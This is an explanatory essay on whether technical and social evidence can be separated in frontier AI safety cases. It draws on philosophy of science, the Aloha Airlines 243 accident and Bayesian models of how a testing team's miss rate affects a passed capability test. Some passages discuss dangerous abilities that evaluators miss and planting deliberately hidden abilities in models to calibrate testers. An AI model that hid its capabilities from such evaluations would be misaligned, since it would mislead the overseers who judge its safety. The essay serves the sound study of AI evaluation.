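# Whether technical and social evidence can be separated in AI safety cases

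## What a safety case is, and what counts as technical or social evidence

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The practice began formally in the UK nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and later spread to petrochemical plants, railways, defence and aerospace. Since about 2024, researchers and companies have been adapting it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Several leading AI developers now refer to safety cases in their risk policies, though the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes adoption as limited and the method's fit to general-purpose AI as contested.

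A safety case contains both technical and social evidence. Technical evidence concerns the system and includes test results, measurements, proofs and analyses of how the system fails. Social evidence concerns the people and institutions behind the system, and includes organisational evidence and economic factors. Organisational evidence covers the competence and independence of the people who build and test the system, their procedures and culture, and who can overrule whom. Economic factors are costs, deadlines, revenue and competition, where these may affect how people produce the evidence or how much risk they accept. The question is whether anyone can judge the technical evidence without the social evidence, and whether the distinction reflects a difference in the evidence or how people habitually classify it.

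### The parts of a safety case

Many AI safety cases use a notation made up of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement, usually about the system. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues note in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) that claims near the top of a case tend to be vague ("the system cannot help an attacker"), while those at the bottom are narrow enough for a test result to support them directly.

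An argument joins one level of the case to the next. Goemans and colleagues mainly use two kinds of argument. Decomposition splits a claim into parts that together cover it. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar, so that "the model is bad at finding security holes" becomes "the model failed this set of tasks in finding security holes". The substitution works only if the tasks resemble the real job, and the case has to state that assumption as a separate claim. The case also lists defeaters, which are reasons the evidence might fail to support the claim.

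In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) define evidence as observable facts that support a safety case's claims. Their examples range from capability tests and mathematical proofs to expert judgement and documents describing a company's policies and internal governance, so the definition includes social evidence. However, they require the top claim to be about an outcome (the system is safe enough) rather than a process (the team used the best available tests). A record of good procedure may therefore support the claim of safety but cannot replace it.

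Every case also has a context: the version of the system, who can use it and how, which safeguards are running, and how long the argument is meant to hold. Context can change what kind of case it is. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives the example of a Google DeepMind case presented as one about inability, meaning that the model lacks the dangerous skill whatever the safeguards. The case assumed oversight of the model, so it was arguably about control, and a customer who buys the model does not get that oversight with it.

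The last part is the confidence argument, which explains why readers should believe the evidence and reasoning. It comes from *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, in which Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues describe how software test results can mislead. The test cases may be badly defined or cover too little. The testers may not follow the procedure, or may test the wrong version by accident, and something may corrupt the results before anyone analyses them. Hawkins and colleagues therefore propose writing two arguments. The safety argument may contain only claims about the system and its parts, each with a role in the causal chain leading to a hazard. The confidence argument attaches to it at marked points, wherever the author draws an inference, relies on context or cites evidence.

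The confidence argument must show that a piece of evidence is trustworthy and that it is the right evidence for the claim. Some gaps in knowledge always remain. Whoever writes the safety case deals with each gap by arguing that contrary evidence probably does not exist, that the rest of the case hardly depends on the point in question, or both.

The developer normally writes the case. A reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a decision-maker, such as a board of directors or a regulator, accepts or rejects it. Sometimes the same body reviews the case and makes the decision. Buhl and colleagues report that in nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator must approve a safety case before licensing a facility. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 112 studies, propose in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* adding a registry of approved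 versions so that overseers can trace later changes. Under any of these arrangements, the decision-maker is unlikely to have run the tests.

### A running example

Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot carry out a network attack unaided, because the model failed a set of test tasks. This is an inability claim, the simplest kind to argue for. Buhl and colleagues expected such claims to stop working once models acquired dangerous skills, so it is best to picture a fairly modest model. The claim rests on at least five things:

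- The scores, which record how many tasks the model solved.
- The choice of tasks. These are typically capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to recover a hidden string of text from a target computer.
- The effort and time that testers spent on elicitation, which is the work of drawing out the most a model can do. Testers try better prompts, give the model software tools, or train it further on worked examples.
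- The testers' independence: who employs them, who pays them and who could hold back their findings.
- The launch date, which management set before testing began.

The scores are about as clear an example of technical evidence as any. Even a score from a run on the wrong version of the model is technical evidence, though it is bad evidence.

Independence can mean two things in a safety case. The first, who pays whom, also looks clearly organisational. The second is whether several lines of argument are free of a shared hidden weakness, which Hawkins and colleagues want authors to check. Two firms that build their tests from the same public exercises are independent as businesses, but their results could be wrong for the same reason, and that is a technical fact about the tests. Lee and colleagues found that many published safety cases give no indication of whether their evidence is independent.

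The choice of tasks is harder to classify as technical or social. Whether the tasks resemble a real attack is a technical question, and an experiment can help answer it by having novices and trained people attempt the same tasks and checking whether the scores track their skill. Why someone chose those tasks is a question of motive. Goemans and colleagues list as a defeater the possibility that evaluators under commercial pressure to release a model might choose tasks on which it does badly. An honest team could choose the same tasks as a biased one. An assessor who suspects bias will want the experiment more, but would want the same experiment.

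Elicitation is the hardest item to classify as technical or social. Prompts, tools and extra training are technical, but the hours, staff and budget spent on them are facts about the company, where someone decides when to stop. Goemans and colleagues suggest that testers continue until further effort brings diminishing returns. This rule isn't purely technical, because results that level off after two days may show only what testers can achieve in two days. How much effort is enough also depends on the attacker being considered, since a hostile state will try harder than a beginner. Goemans and colleagues accept both further training of the model and audits of the company's quality management as evidence about elicitation.

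The launch date limits the hours available for elicitation, though it seems purely economic and doesn't change how well a model can attack networks. It can also enter into the technical evidence. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case that includes a margin for the gains expected from one year of better prompting and tooling, and in a case like that the technical forecast depends partly on the release date.

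So the label often depends on what an assessor wants to know about an item. The tasks count as technical evidence when the question is what they measure, and as organisational or economic evidence when the question is why the company chose them.

### Three meanings of "separate"

Someone who asks whether technical and social evidence can be separated may be asking any of three questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

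The first is whether every item can be labelled technical or social. In the running example, most items in the file probably can, if the assessor is willing to split them. "The choice of tasks" becomes one statement about what the tasks measure and another about who picked them and under what pressure. Elicitation can be split in a similar way, though its borderline parts are more open to dispute.

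The second question, about weighing, is whether an assessor can judge how strongly a technical item supports the claim while knowing nothing about the people and money involved. A failed test is good evidence that a model lacks an ability only if a model with that ability would probably have passed, which depends on how well the testers drew the ability out. With full transcripts and training logs, a reviewer might settle this from the technical record alone. She might also rerun some of the tests herself, as Buhl and colleagues recommend. If she has only a table of scores, learning that the team had two days for testing should lower her confidence, by an amount that depends on how often hurried testers miss an ability the model has. An assessor may therefore be able to weigh technical evidence on its own in a well-documented case but not in a thinly documented one.

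The third is whether a company can file the two kinds of evidence in separate documents and send them to separate reviewers. A company could clearly do this now.

Being able to file technical and social evidence separately does not mean that they can be weighed separately. Hawkins and colleagues divided a safety case into two documents, a safety argument and a confidence argument, and reported that the core argument became shorter and clearer. But they also linked the documents point by point, and they held that nobody will believe an argument whose assertions lack justification. Someone who reads only the safety argument learns what the developer asserts, but needs the confidence argument to know how far to believe it.

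The same thing happens in the running example if one reviewer gets the scores, tasks and elicitation settings, and another gets the contracts, budget and calendar. The first concludes that the scores support the claim provided that elicitation was adequate. The second finds that elicitation stopped the evening before launch. Both have done their jobs properly, but neither can yet tell how strongly the scores support the claim. A third person has to combine the findings and, unless the technical record already settles the matter, will use the social information to decide how much to rely on the scores. Filing the two kinds of evidence separately would lose nothing if technical evidence could be fully assessed without social information.

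The division that Hawkins and colleagues made does not separate technical from social evidence. In their worked example, a hypothetical insulin pump, patients may have altered the pump so that the design document no longer describes it. The confidence argument contains two replies to this worry. The first is that patients are generally responsible people and nobody has reported tampering, and the second is that the pump's own checks would very probably detect it. Evidence about people and evidence about the device therefore appear in the same document, and the second reply makes the case depend less on the first.

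In *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases*, Gleirscher and Carlan (2017) make a different division. Citing the computer scientist John Rushby, they treat confidence in the argument as mostly a technical problem, but say confidence in the evidence has technical, social and philosophical sources. If they are right, social questions arise even about test results, which most people would call technical.

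### Principled and conventional lines

A line between two kinds of evidence is principled if a difference in the evidence itself determines where it falls, so that competent assessors would draw it in the same place. It is conventional if agreement, rule or habit determines where it falls, and people could have drawn it elsewhere. The line between odd and even numbers is principled, while the line between hills and mountains is conventional. A conventional line may still be very useful, for instance as the best way to divide work among reviewers, but it cannot justify ignoring the evidence on the other side.

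If assessors from different industries who share no rulebook sorted the same file into technical and social evidence in the same way, including awkward items such as elicitation time, that would support a principled line between the two. Agreement among people who all trained on one standard would be much weaker evidence. Disagreement among assessors who accept all the same facts would suggest a conventional line if it followed their employers or their rules. So would an item changing sides after a new regulation or an accident, when nothing about the item had changed.

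Weighing the evidence needs a different test. An assessor judges how strongly the scores support the claim, then learns about the deadline and who paid the testers. If competent assessors with good records leave their judgements unchanged, and have good reason to, the weight of the technical evidence doesn't depend on those social facts. If they revise their judgements and can explain why, it does. However, confidence judgements are hard to reproduce in any case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes the difficulty outsiders have in trusting an argument whose probabilities the developer assigned subjectively. Wide disagreement between assessors could therefore come from loose judgement rather than social facts, so it is better to compare each assessor's judgement before and after she learns those facts.

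Researchers who classify the evidence for AI safety cases have already run a small and accidental version of the sorting test:

- Goemans and colleagues divide evidence into technical and social, with best practices as their example of the social kind. They put independent review under a different heading, the contrast between internal and external evidence.
- Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, contrast technical evidence with operational evidence. They count evidence about the training process as technical, and information security, emergency response and safety culture (an organisation's shared habits and priorities in dealing with hazards) as operational.
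- Lee and colleagues have seven families of evidence and no social family. Governance documents share a family with operating logs.

These groups worked on the same technology within about two years, yet drew the line between technical and social evidence differently. That is some evidence that the line is a matter of convention, but I would not call it strong, since none of the groups was looking for a boundary that others would have to accept. Wasil and colleagues describe their technical categories as a heuristic, and Lee and colleagues deliberately let theirs overlap.

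## Philosophical arguments for and against a principled line

Research groups disagree about how to sort AI safety evidence, but this only weakly supports the view that the line between technical and social evidence is a matter of convention. A stronger argument would show that even careful assessors with all the facts about the system must at some point rely on something other than those facts. Sociologists and philosophers of science have argued for roughly this, based on how tests work, the consequences of mistakes, and how people have used the label "scientific" in disputes. Most of this work is older than AI safety cases and much of it concerns physics or medicine, but it applies to safety cases fairly directly.

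### Whether a test resembles real use

The sociologists Harry Collins (1985) and Trevor Pinch (1993) started from what has to be true before a test can support a claim. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A test supports a claim about a system in use only if the test resembles the use in the respects that matter.
2. Indefinitely many things might matter, and testers can control only some of them.
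3. Any further test of the resemblance would itself have to resemble real use in the respects that matter.
4. So at some point testers accept a resemblance that no test has established.

In *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (2019), the sociologist John Downer gives an example from biology. In the late 1990s a German company modified a common bacterium to turn plant waste into alcohol. The US Environmental Protection Agency's first tests used sterile soil. Researchers at the University of Oregon then added sludge containing the live bacterium to soil with its normal micro-organisms, and the wheat growing there died within two weeks. People still dispute how close this came to an ecological disaster, and the lead researcher withdrew her claim that the agency had formally approved field trials. But the sterile soil lacked the micro-organisms found in a field, and the first tests did not show that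 this difference mattered.

Collins found a tighter circularity in disputes over new phenomena, which he called the experimenter's regress. Physicists who disagreed about whether anyone had detected gravitational waves also disagreed about whose detector worked. A working detector is one that gives the right answer, but they were arguing about what the right answer was. The model that fails every network-attack task raises the same problem, because good elicitation would find the skill if the model had it, which is what the test was meant to determine.

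The physicist Allan Franklin replied that experimenters often have good reasons for trusting one result over another. The most familiar is calibration, in which they feed the apparatus a signal of known strength and check that it registers. AI testers could do something similar by training a model to hide a skill and seeing whether a separate elicitation team recovers it. *Allan Franklin's Transcendental Physics* (1990) objects that much depends on what "good reasons" means, and points out that Franklin's probability calculations do not reproduce the judgements scientists made at the time. Collins could add that a deliberately hidden skill may differ from one that nobody has drawn out yet. That worry is fair, but it is a specific technical one that testers could investigate.

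The regress also doesn't arise where success is obvious. Some of Collins's early research was on scientists trying to build lasers, and it was easy to tell whether a laser worked. He recalls in an interview, Fetz and Collins (2018), that everyone whose laser worked had spent time with someone who already had a working one, and that the people whose lasers failed had not. Scientists' social contacts therefore predicted whether their lasers worked, which is a problem for anyone who wants to keep social and technical evidence apart. But Collins could discover this only because he could see which lasers worked. With elicitation, nobody can see whether the team missed something, so an assessor would want to know the team's record.

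The argument from testing therefore shows that a test result does not by itself determine how much weight it deserves. To show that social facts help determine that weight, the argument needs the further premise that people judge whether a test resembles actual use by trust, training or custom. Sometimes they do, but they may also have a theory of the material and decades of service records, which are technical evidence too, though they can be wrong.

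### Aloha Airlines flight 243

On 28 April 1988, a Boeing 737 flying between Hawaiian islands lost an eighteen-foot strip of its fuselage at 24,000 feet. The accident killed a flight attendant and injured 65 people, but the pilots landed the plane. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, calls it an epistemic accident, meaning one caused by a false technical assumption that engineers had good reason to hold.

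Boeing had divided the aircraft's skin into panels ten inches square, with straps between them to stop a tear from spreading. If the skin ruptured, it would flap open around one panel and let the air out, and the rest of the fuselage would hold. The design allowed for a tear of up to 40 inches across two panels, because engineers believed a broken engine blade would cause the worst damage. They tested this by driving two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section, and the skin opened as planned. They also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice its intended life, and found no major cracks. Later they retested an old airframe, which also behaved as predicted.

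These tests measured a fuselage's wear by the number of flights. The Hawaiian aircraft had made a great many short flights, but it was also nineteen years old, had always operated in warm salt air, and had poorly bonded sheets of metal in its skin. Salt water got between the sheets, corroded them and put stress on the rivets. Tiny cracks formed around a row of rivet holes and suddenly joined into one longer than 40 inches, which the straps could not stop. Engineers knew about such cracks but believed that none could grow from undetectable to 40 inches between two inspections.

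The design and the tests shared an assumption, so the tests could not expose it. Downer expects accidents of this kind to be more common in highly innovative systems, where engineers have less experience, and to recur until someone finds the false assumption. Two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up within months of each other in 1954, both because stress concentrated at the corners of their square windows.

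The Aloha accident, though, is a weaker argument against separating technical from social evidence than it appears. Downer describes epistemic accidents as having an "extra-social" explanation, meaning that they can happen even when nobody ignored a warning, and there may be nothing in the organisation to fix. On this account, reading all of Boeing's budgets, contracts and staff records would not have changed a reviewer's trust in the fuselage, because the knowledge engineers lacked was about metal. If this explanation is complete, the accident shows that good technical evidence can mislead, but gives no reason to think social evidence would have helped.

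A purely technical explanation is probably incomplete, because some of the missing facts were about people. The glue in early 737s came on a tape that assembly workers had to keep refrigerated until it was in place. If the tape was too cold it gathered moisture, and if it was too warm it began to set early. Either way, the sheets bonded badly. The glue was unreliable even when workers did everything right, since it tended to stick to the oxide on the aluminium instead of the metal. Whether the test fuselage resembled the ones in service therefore depended partly on how a factory handled its tape. The industry already knew that some early fuselages had flaws, and someone familiar with the factory's record would have had a reason to ask for a fatigue test on a badly bonded fuselage.

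The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the accident, offered a rival explanation, pointing to deficiencies in Aloha's maintenance. The airline answered that the aircraft complied with all the relevant federal requirements, and Downer thinks it telling that few if any sanctions followed. If the Board was right, evidence about how the airline ran its inspections would have mattered a good deal. People thus disagreed about whether to blame the same accident on a false belief about metal or on bad practice at the airline, and the airline's answer, at least, suited its interests. Downer accepts in his 2019 chapter that any particular example of an epistemic accident is open to dispute.

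### The cost of being wrong

A second argument concerns the step from evidence to acceptance. It would apply even if everyone agreed about what the tests showed. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, sets out what philosophers now call the argument from inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
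2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So to accept a hypothesis is to decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. So making value judgements is part of a scientist's job.

Rudner compares a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxin with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. Evidence that would satisfy anyone about the buckles would not be enough for the drug. Statisticians also decide how much evidence is enough when they set a significance level. If they choose 5 per cent, they accept a one-in-twenty chance of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true, and the mathematics does not require them to choose 5 per cent instead of 1.

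Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, accepts most of this but concludes that if accepting a hypothesis requires value judgements, scientists should not accept hypotheses. They should report how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do. His reason is that one hypothesis can bear on many decisions, and no single verdict suits them all. Suppose that tests make it very probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The same probability may be high enough for inoculating pet monkeys but too low for inoculating children.

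The rule of rational choice that Jeffrey uses shows how the work would divide. Let *p* be the probability that a system is safe, *B* the benefit of using it if it is safe, and *L* the loss from using it if it isn't. Leaving it unused brings neither. Using it is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which is the same as

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *B*).

Jeffrey's example is deciding whether to skate on a frozen lake. If a soaking is as bad as an afternoon's skating is good, the threshold is 0.5, so someone who is 80 per cent sure that the ice will hold should skate. If a soaking is ten times as bad, the threshold rises to about 0.91 and she should stay off, although her confidence in the ice is the same. Experts supply the probability *p* that the ice will hold, while whoever has to live with the result supplies the loss *L* and the benefit *B*.

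Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports that the probability is *p* has accepted the hypothesis that it is *p*, and so has made a value judgement. Jeffrey answers that scientists should not accept any hypothesis, including this one. But he considers the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view, and he admits that the view needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence makes hypotheses probable.

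A safety case is a hard test for Jeffrey's proposal. Its top claim is that the system is safe enough, and nobody can accept that without deciding how much risk is too much. The case also specifies a use and a setting, which removes most of the worry about one verdict serving many decisions. Jeffrey grants that in industrial quality control, the context usually makes the product's intended use clear.

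His defenders could respond by rewriting the top claim. The developer would argue only that the chance of a successful attack during a year of deployment is below some figure, and a regulator would decide whether that figure is low enough. This would be an improvement, because it makes the main value judgement visible and gives it to someone with a better right to make it. But the developer would still make value judgements, because its testers have to decide when to stop elicitation, how to score a run in which the model nearly succeeded, and which unlikely objections to leave uninvestigated before anyone can calculate the figure. A team that is very afraid of missing a dangerous skill will test for longer and count the near miss as a success. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, takes up the 1950s debate and similarly argues that values enter even when scientists are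 justifying a claim by evidence.

Reporting results also makes the line harder to draw. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. For example, a safety reviewer who must write "high", "medium" or "low" confidence may have a level of confidence that falls between two of these. She then has to round up or down, and the more prudent choice depends on which mistake would be worse.

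None of this makes evidence about the developer indispensable, since the harm an attack would do is not evidence that it will happen. But inductive risk does give readers a reason to ask whose losses the testers had in mind. If delay costs the company money, while a successful attack would mostly hurt other people, the company may accept less testing than those people would want. A bare statement that elicitation was "adequate" doesn't show which standard the testers used, but readers with a full log can apply their own.

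### Who decides what counts as technical

In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn coined the term "boundary-work" for efforts to mark some activities as scientific and others as not. One of his cases was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who described science as useful and grounded in observation when competing with the clergy for authority, but emphasised theory and the pursuit of knowledge for its own sake when competing with engineers. The science policy scholar Sheila Jasanoff later examined how US regulatory agencies and their scientific advisers negotiated over which tasks were scientific and which were political.

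The argument from these cases is that people negotiate the boundary and could have negotiated a different one. If it followed a real difference, they would draw it by the same features every time. In practice, they choose features that suit the dispute they are in, and the winners gain authority over whatever ends up on the scientific side.

*Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) describes a similar dispute over the meaning of "safety". The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights included discrimination and bias among the harms that safe systems should avoid. California's SB 1047 focused on mass casualties and very large financial damage. A model could satisfy either document and fail the other. If a developer classifies discrimination as an ethical issue rather than a safety issue, the safety case will leave out tests for discrimination, and no test result can show whether that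 classification was right.

Still, the history alone doesn't prove that there is no underlying difference, because people also argue self-servingly about real differences. A factory owner and his neighbours may each define "harmless smoke" to suit themselves, but whether the smoke poisons people doesn't depend on their definitions.

The older view that Gieryn and others were reacting against owes a lot to the sociologist Robert Merton. In the 1940s he described a norm he called universalism, under which scientists should judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it. On this norm, a failed capability test counts the same whether the developer or its fiercest critic ran it. The norm forbids discounting a result because of the tester's nationality or religion, but it doesn't obviously forbid using social evidence such as a general finding that hurried testers miss more, so long as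 assessors apply the finding to every hurried team. The norm is easiest to follow when other people can repeat the test, and outsiders often can't do that because they have no access to the model.

### The dispute over Collins and Evans

Collins later tried to restore a boundary. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Robert Evans (2002) argue that sociologists had become so good at dissolving the distinction between experts and everyone else that they could no longer say who should take part in a technical decision. They point out that governments have to decide before scientists agree, and so need a way to identify experts in the meantime. They propose separating technical input, which comes from people with relevant experience, whether or not they are certified, from political input, which comes from citizens and the people a decision affects. Under this proposal, scientists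 working outside their own specialism have the same standing as other citizens.

The two authors accept that politics affects science. They cite historian Steven Shapin's study of brain researchers in nineteenth-century Edinburgh, whose conclusions reflected their positions in local politics. But they say it would have been wrong for those researchers to consult Edinburgh politicians about the structure of the brain. Politics may influence a scientific conclusion without being a legitimate reason for it.

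This seems right, and it applies to safety cases. A launch date may influence which tasks the testers choose. It is no reason to believe that the model is safe, but it may be a reason to doubt the testing. Collins and Evans want scientists to minimise outside influence on esoteric research, which nobody can do without first looking for that influence. They also say that their paper is only indirectly about whether scientists and their institutions are trustworthy. Their theory therefore helps to decide who should answer a technical question, but it is much less useful for judging how far to believe the answer when the experts work for the company selling the product.

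Jasanoff (2003), in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies*, raised a more basic objection to Collins and Evans, that expertise is not just a skill people have, because institutions and political cultures help determine which expertise counts as relevant. In her view, the public takes part in technical decisions to hold experts accountable as well as to add to their knowledge. Wynne (2003), in *Seasick on the Third Wave*, raised another basic objection, that they treated public controversies as disputes over statements experts can find true or false, when people are often disputing which question to ask. Wynne (2008) complained that Collins and Evans had misunderstood his work, and asked whether such disputes are about expertise at all or about people's "concerns and meanings".

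Wynne's point clearly applies to the running example. Experts can test whether a model can carry out a network attack unaided. But somebody chose to limit the claim to unaided attacks. A model that fails on its own might still greatly help a competent criminal, and better testing of the original claim would never reveal this.

Collins and Evans replied to their critics in *King Canute meets the Beach Boys* (2003) and continued to defend the distinction. In *The politics and policy of the Third Wave* (2010), Collins, Weinel and Evans present it as a sequence of steps. They argue that people should ask and answer as many technical questions as is reasonable, give the answers the widest exposure, and then make a decision, which is always political. This partly answers Wynne's objection if the public can send the experts back with a different question, but not if the developer chooses the question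 and nobody else can change it.

Collins and Evans say that specialists should judge what is true within their specialism because "this is the kind of society we like". This reason defends a conventional boundary, and they never claimed that the nature of the evidence fixes it. However, they plainly don't think that any other boundary would have done as well.

### A conventional line with a purpose

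The middle position holds that the line between technical and social evidence is a convention, but that some places to draw it are better than others, just as eighteen is a better voting age than eight. A summary in Cardiff University's *Three Dimensions of Expertise* takes a similar approach to science in general. It presents rules of conduct such as Merton's, which people once thought distinguished science from everything else, as possible aspirations instead.

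Applied to safety cases, this position holds roughly that no property of a piece of evidence makes it technical for every purpose, but that dividing a case between reviewers is still useful. People who can interpret an elicitation log often can't interpret a contract. A separate technical review also makes it harder for a manager to downplay a bad result for the sake of an approaching launch. Some ways of dividing the evidence serve these purposes better than others, so there are reasons to draw the line in one place rather than another.

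It is reasonable to defend a line between technical and social evidence on the grounds that it serves a purpose, but almost any arrangement could be defended this way. Defenders of the line have to name the purpose and show that the line serves it better than the alternatives, including having no line. One could test this empirical claim by planting flaws in a set of safety cases, giving some of the cases to separate technical and organisational reviewers and others to joint panels, and counting how many flaws each arrangement catches.

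Defenders of a line between technical and social evidence also have to show whose purpose it serves. A rule that keeps budgets out of the technical file might protect testers from managers, but it might also let managers avoid questions about the testing, and a company would give the first reason in either case. One way to tell is to check whether the company still follows the rule when it is inconvenient. If it refuses to let a tight deadline count against a favourable result, it shouldn't cite the same deadline as a reason for not following up an unfavourable one.

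The hardest thing to show is that separate technical and social reviews would not miss anything important. If separate reviewers had examined the 737, the metallurgist could reasonably have assumed that the sheets were properly bonded. The factory inspector could reasonably have treated the refrigerated tape as a matter of workmanship that didn't affect whether the straps would stop a tear. Both files would have looked complete. To prevent this, someone has to go through the technical file, find the assumptions that depend on what people did, and have the authority to order another test.

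## What probability models show about separating the evidence

Anyone who searches a technical file for assumptions about what people did will find a great many, and most of them won't matter. Probability theory offers a fairly exact way to tell which ones do. Let O be a fact about the organisation, such as how long the testers had. An assessor who already has the test result can ignore O if learning it would not change her probability for the safety claim:

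P(claim | test, O) = P(claim | test)

The vertical bar means "given". If the equation holds whatever O turns out to be, the claim is conditionally independent of O given the test, and philosophers say that the test screens off O. Whether the equation holds depends on what else the assessor knows, so the same deadline can matter in one safety case and not in another.

### A careful team and a rushed team

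The running example, with invented numbers, shows what happens when the equation fails. The developer's model failed every network-attack task, which counts as a pass on the safety test. Suppose the assessor assigned a probability of 0.2, before the test, to the model having the dangerous ability. A model without the ability passes 95 per cent of the time, with false alarms in the other 5 per cent. A model with the ability passes only if the testers miss it, which happens 5 per cent of the time with a careful team and 50 per cent with a rushed one.

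If *m* is the miss rate, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the model has the ability after all:

P(ability | pass) = 0.2*m* / (0.2*m* + 0.8 × 0.95)

| What the assessor knows about the team | Miss rate | Probability of the ability after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| It was careful | 5% | 1.3% |
| It was rushed | 50% | 11.6% |
| It is equally likely to have been either | 27.5% on average | 6.7% |

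The test result is the same in all three rows. An assessor who starts in the bottom row and then learns that the team was rushed should raise her probability that the model is dangerous from 6.7 to 11.6 per cent, so the test result does not screen off the fact about the team. A harmless model is 19 times as likely as a dangerous one to pass a careful team's test (95 per cent against 5), but only 1.9 times as likely to pass a rushed team's. A pass from the careful team is therefore evidence ten times as strong.

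How much this matters depends on the assessor's initial estimate. If the assessor had given the model only a 1 per cent chance of having the ability, a pass would lower that to about 0.05 per cent with the careful team and 0.5 per cent with the rushed one. Many decision-makers would treat those two figures alike.

### Measuring the miss rate

In this example the team's working habits affect the conclusion only through the miss rate. An assessor who knows the miss rate from another source can therefore ignore the habits:

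P(ability | pass, *m*, O) = P(ability | pass, *m*)

One such source is planted test cases, which apply Franklin's idea of calibration to the testers. Somebody outside the team trains ten models to have the dangerous ability, mixes them with harmless ones, and counts how many the team catches. Suppose it catches all ten. A careful team would do this about 60 per cent of the time, and a rushed team about once in a thousand times. An assessor who began undecided should now be more than 99 per cent sure that the team is careful, without having asked about the deadline. Her probability that the real model has the ability falls from 6.7 to 1.3 per cent.

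That result depends on the assumption that there are only two kinds of team. If she had started by treating every miss rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, she would expect a miss rate of one in twelve after ten catches out of ten. The probability that the real model has the ability would then be about 2.1 per cent. She would need 18 catches out of 18 to bring the expected miss rate down to 5 per cent.

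Planted cases also require trust. As with any calibration, the planted abilities have to resemble real ones. The team also has to work on the real model as it did on the planted ones. If a company allowed two weeks for the trial but two days for the product, the miss rate would be misleadingly low. Whoever plants the cases has to keep them secret and report every result. If that person works for the developer, the assessor has replaced questions about the testers with questions about the person checking them. These are still questions about people, though they may be easier to answer because a contract with an outside laboratory can settle several of them.

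An organisational fact can also affect the claim by changing the assessor's starting probability. A company that hurries its testing may also have hurried when it removed hacking manuals from the model's training data, which would make the model more likely to have the ability. If the starting probability for such a company should be 0.3, the probability that the model has the ability after a pass is 2.2 per cent instead of 1.3, even with a measured miss rate of 5 per cent. To screen off the hurry completely, the assessor would need to know about the training data too.

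Once the assessor knows the miss rate, she can also ignore many technical facts, such as which prompts the testers used and which software tools they gave the model, just as she can ignore when the testers went home. Conditional independence divides evidence in a principled way, because assessors who accept the same probabilities will agree about what they can ignore. But it separates evidence that still matters from evidence that no longer does, and both groups include technical and social facts.

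Independent replication doesn't strictly screen off the first team's quality, but it can make that quality matter less. Suppose a second team, with a known miss rate of 5 per cent, tests the same model and also reports a pass. If the two teams' misses are unrelated, the probability that the model has the ability falls to about 0.07 per cent if the first team was careful and 0.7 per cent if it was rushed. These probabilities still differ by a factor of ten, but the gap between them has shrunk from ten percentage points to less than one, which may be too small to affect the decision.

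Replication across many models can also measure the miss rate. If the second team finds the ability in 40 models, and the first team had already found it in 38 of those, the first team's miss rate is probably about 5 per cent. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many turn up in a later catch. The estimated miss rate will be too low if the ability is hard for everyone to find in some models, because models that both teams overlook appear on neither list.

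### Tests that fail together

The same problem arises when a developer presents two passes as if they were twice the evidence. Suppose one team, equally likely to be careful or rushed, runs two different tests on a model that has the ability. Suppose also that, for a team of known quality, a miss on one test makes a miss on the other no more likely. The chance that both tests miss is

½ × 0.05² + ½ × 0.5² = 12.6 per cent.

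An assessor who treated the tests as independent would square the average miss rate of 27.5 per cent and put the chance of two misses at 7.6 per cent. This is too low because a miss on the first test suggests that the team is rushed, which raises the chance of a second miss to 46 per cent. In general, assuming independence understates the chance of two misses by the variance of the miss rate, so the error is largest when the assessor is least sure how good the team is. After two passes, the probability that the model has the ability is 3.4 per cent, compared with 2.1 per cent if the tests are assumed to be independent.

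If the assessor learns which kind of team it was, the two tests become independent again and she can multiply their probabilities. She needs an organisational fact to do the technical calculation correctly.

Using two teams removes this shared cause but may leave others. The best-known evidence comes from software, where engineers hoped to make very reliable systems by having separate teams write versions of a program that would vote on each output. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. Each version failed on average on about seven in 10,000 inputs, but Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA report in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent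 confidence level. Other researchers confirmed the finding, though some people disputed the experiments' credibility.

People who never meet can still make similar mistakes. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a subtler explanation for why versions fail together, taken from earlier work by Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller. Some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably a hard one, so another version is more likely to fail on it too. The arithmetic is the same as for the team of unknown quality, with the input's difficulty replacing the team's quality. Here the shared cause is technical, as it was for the two firms that built their tests from the same public exercises.

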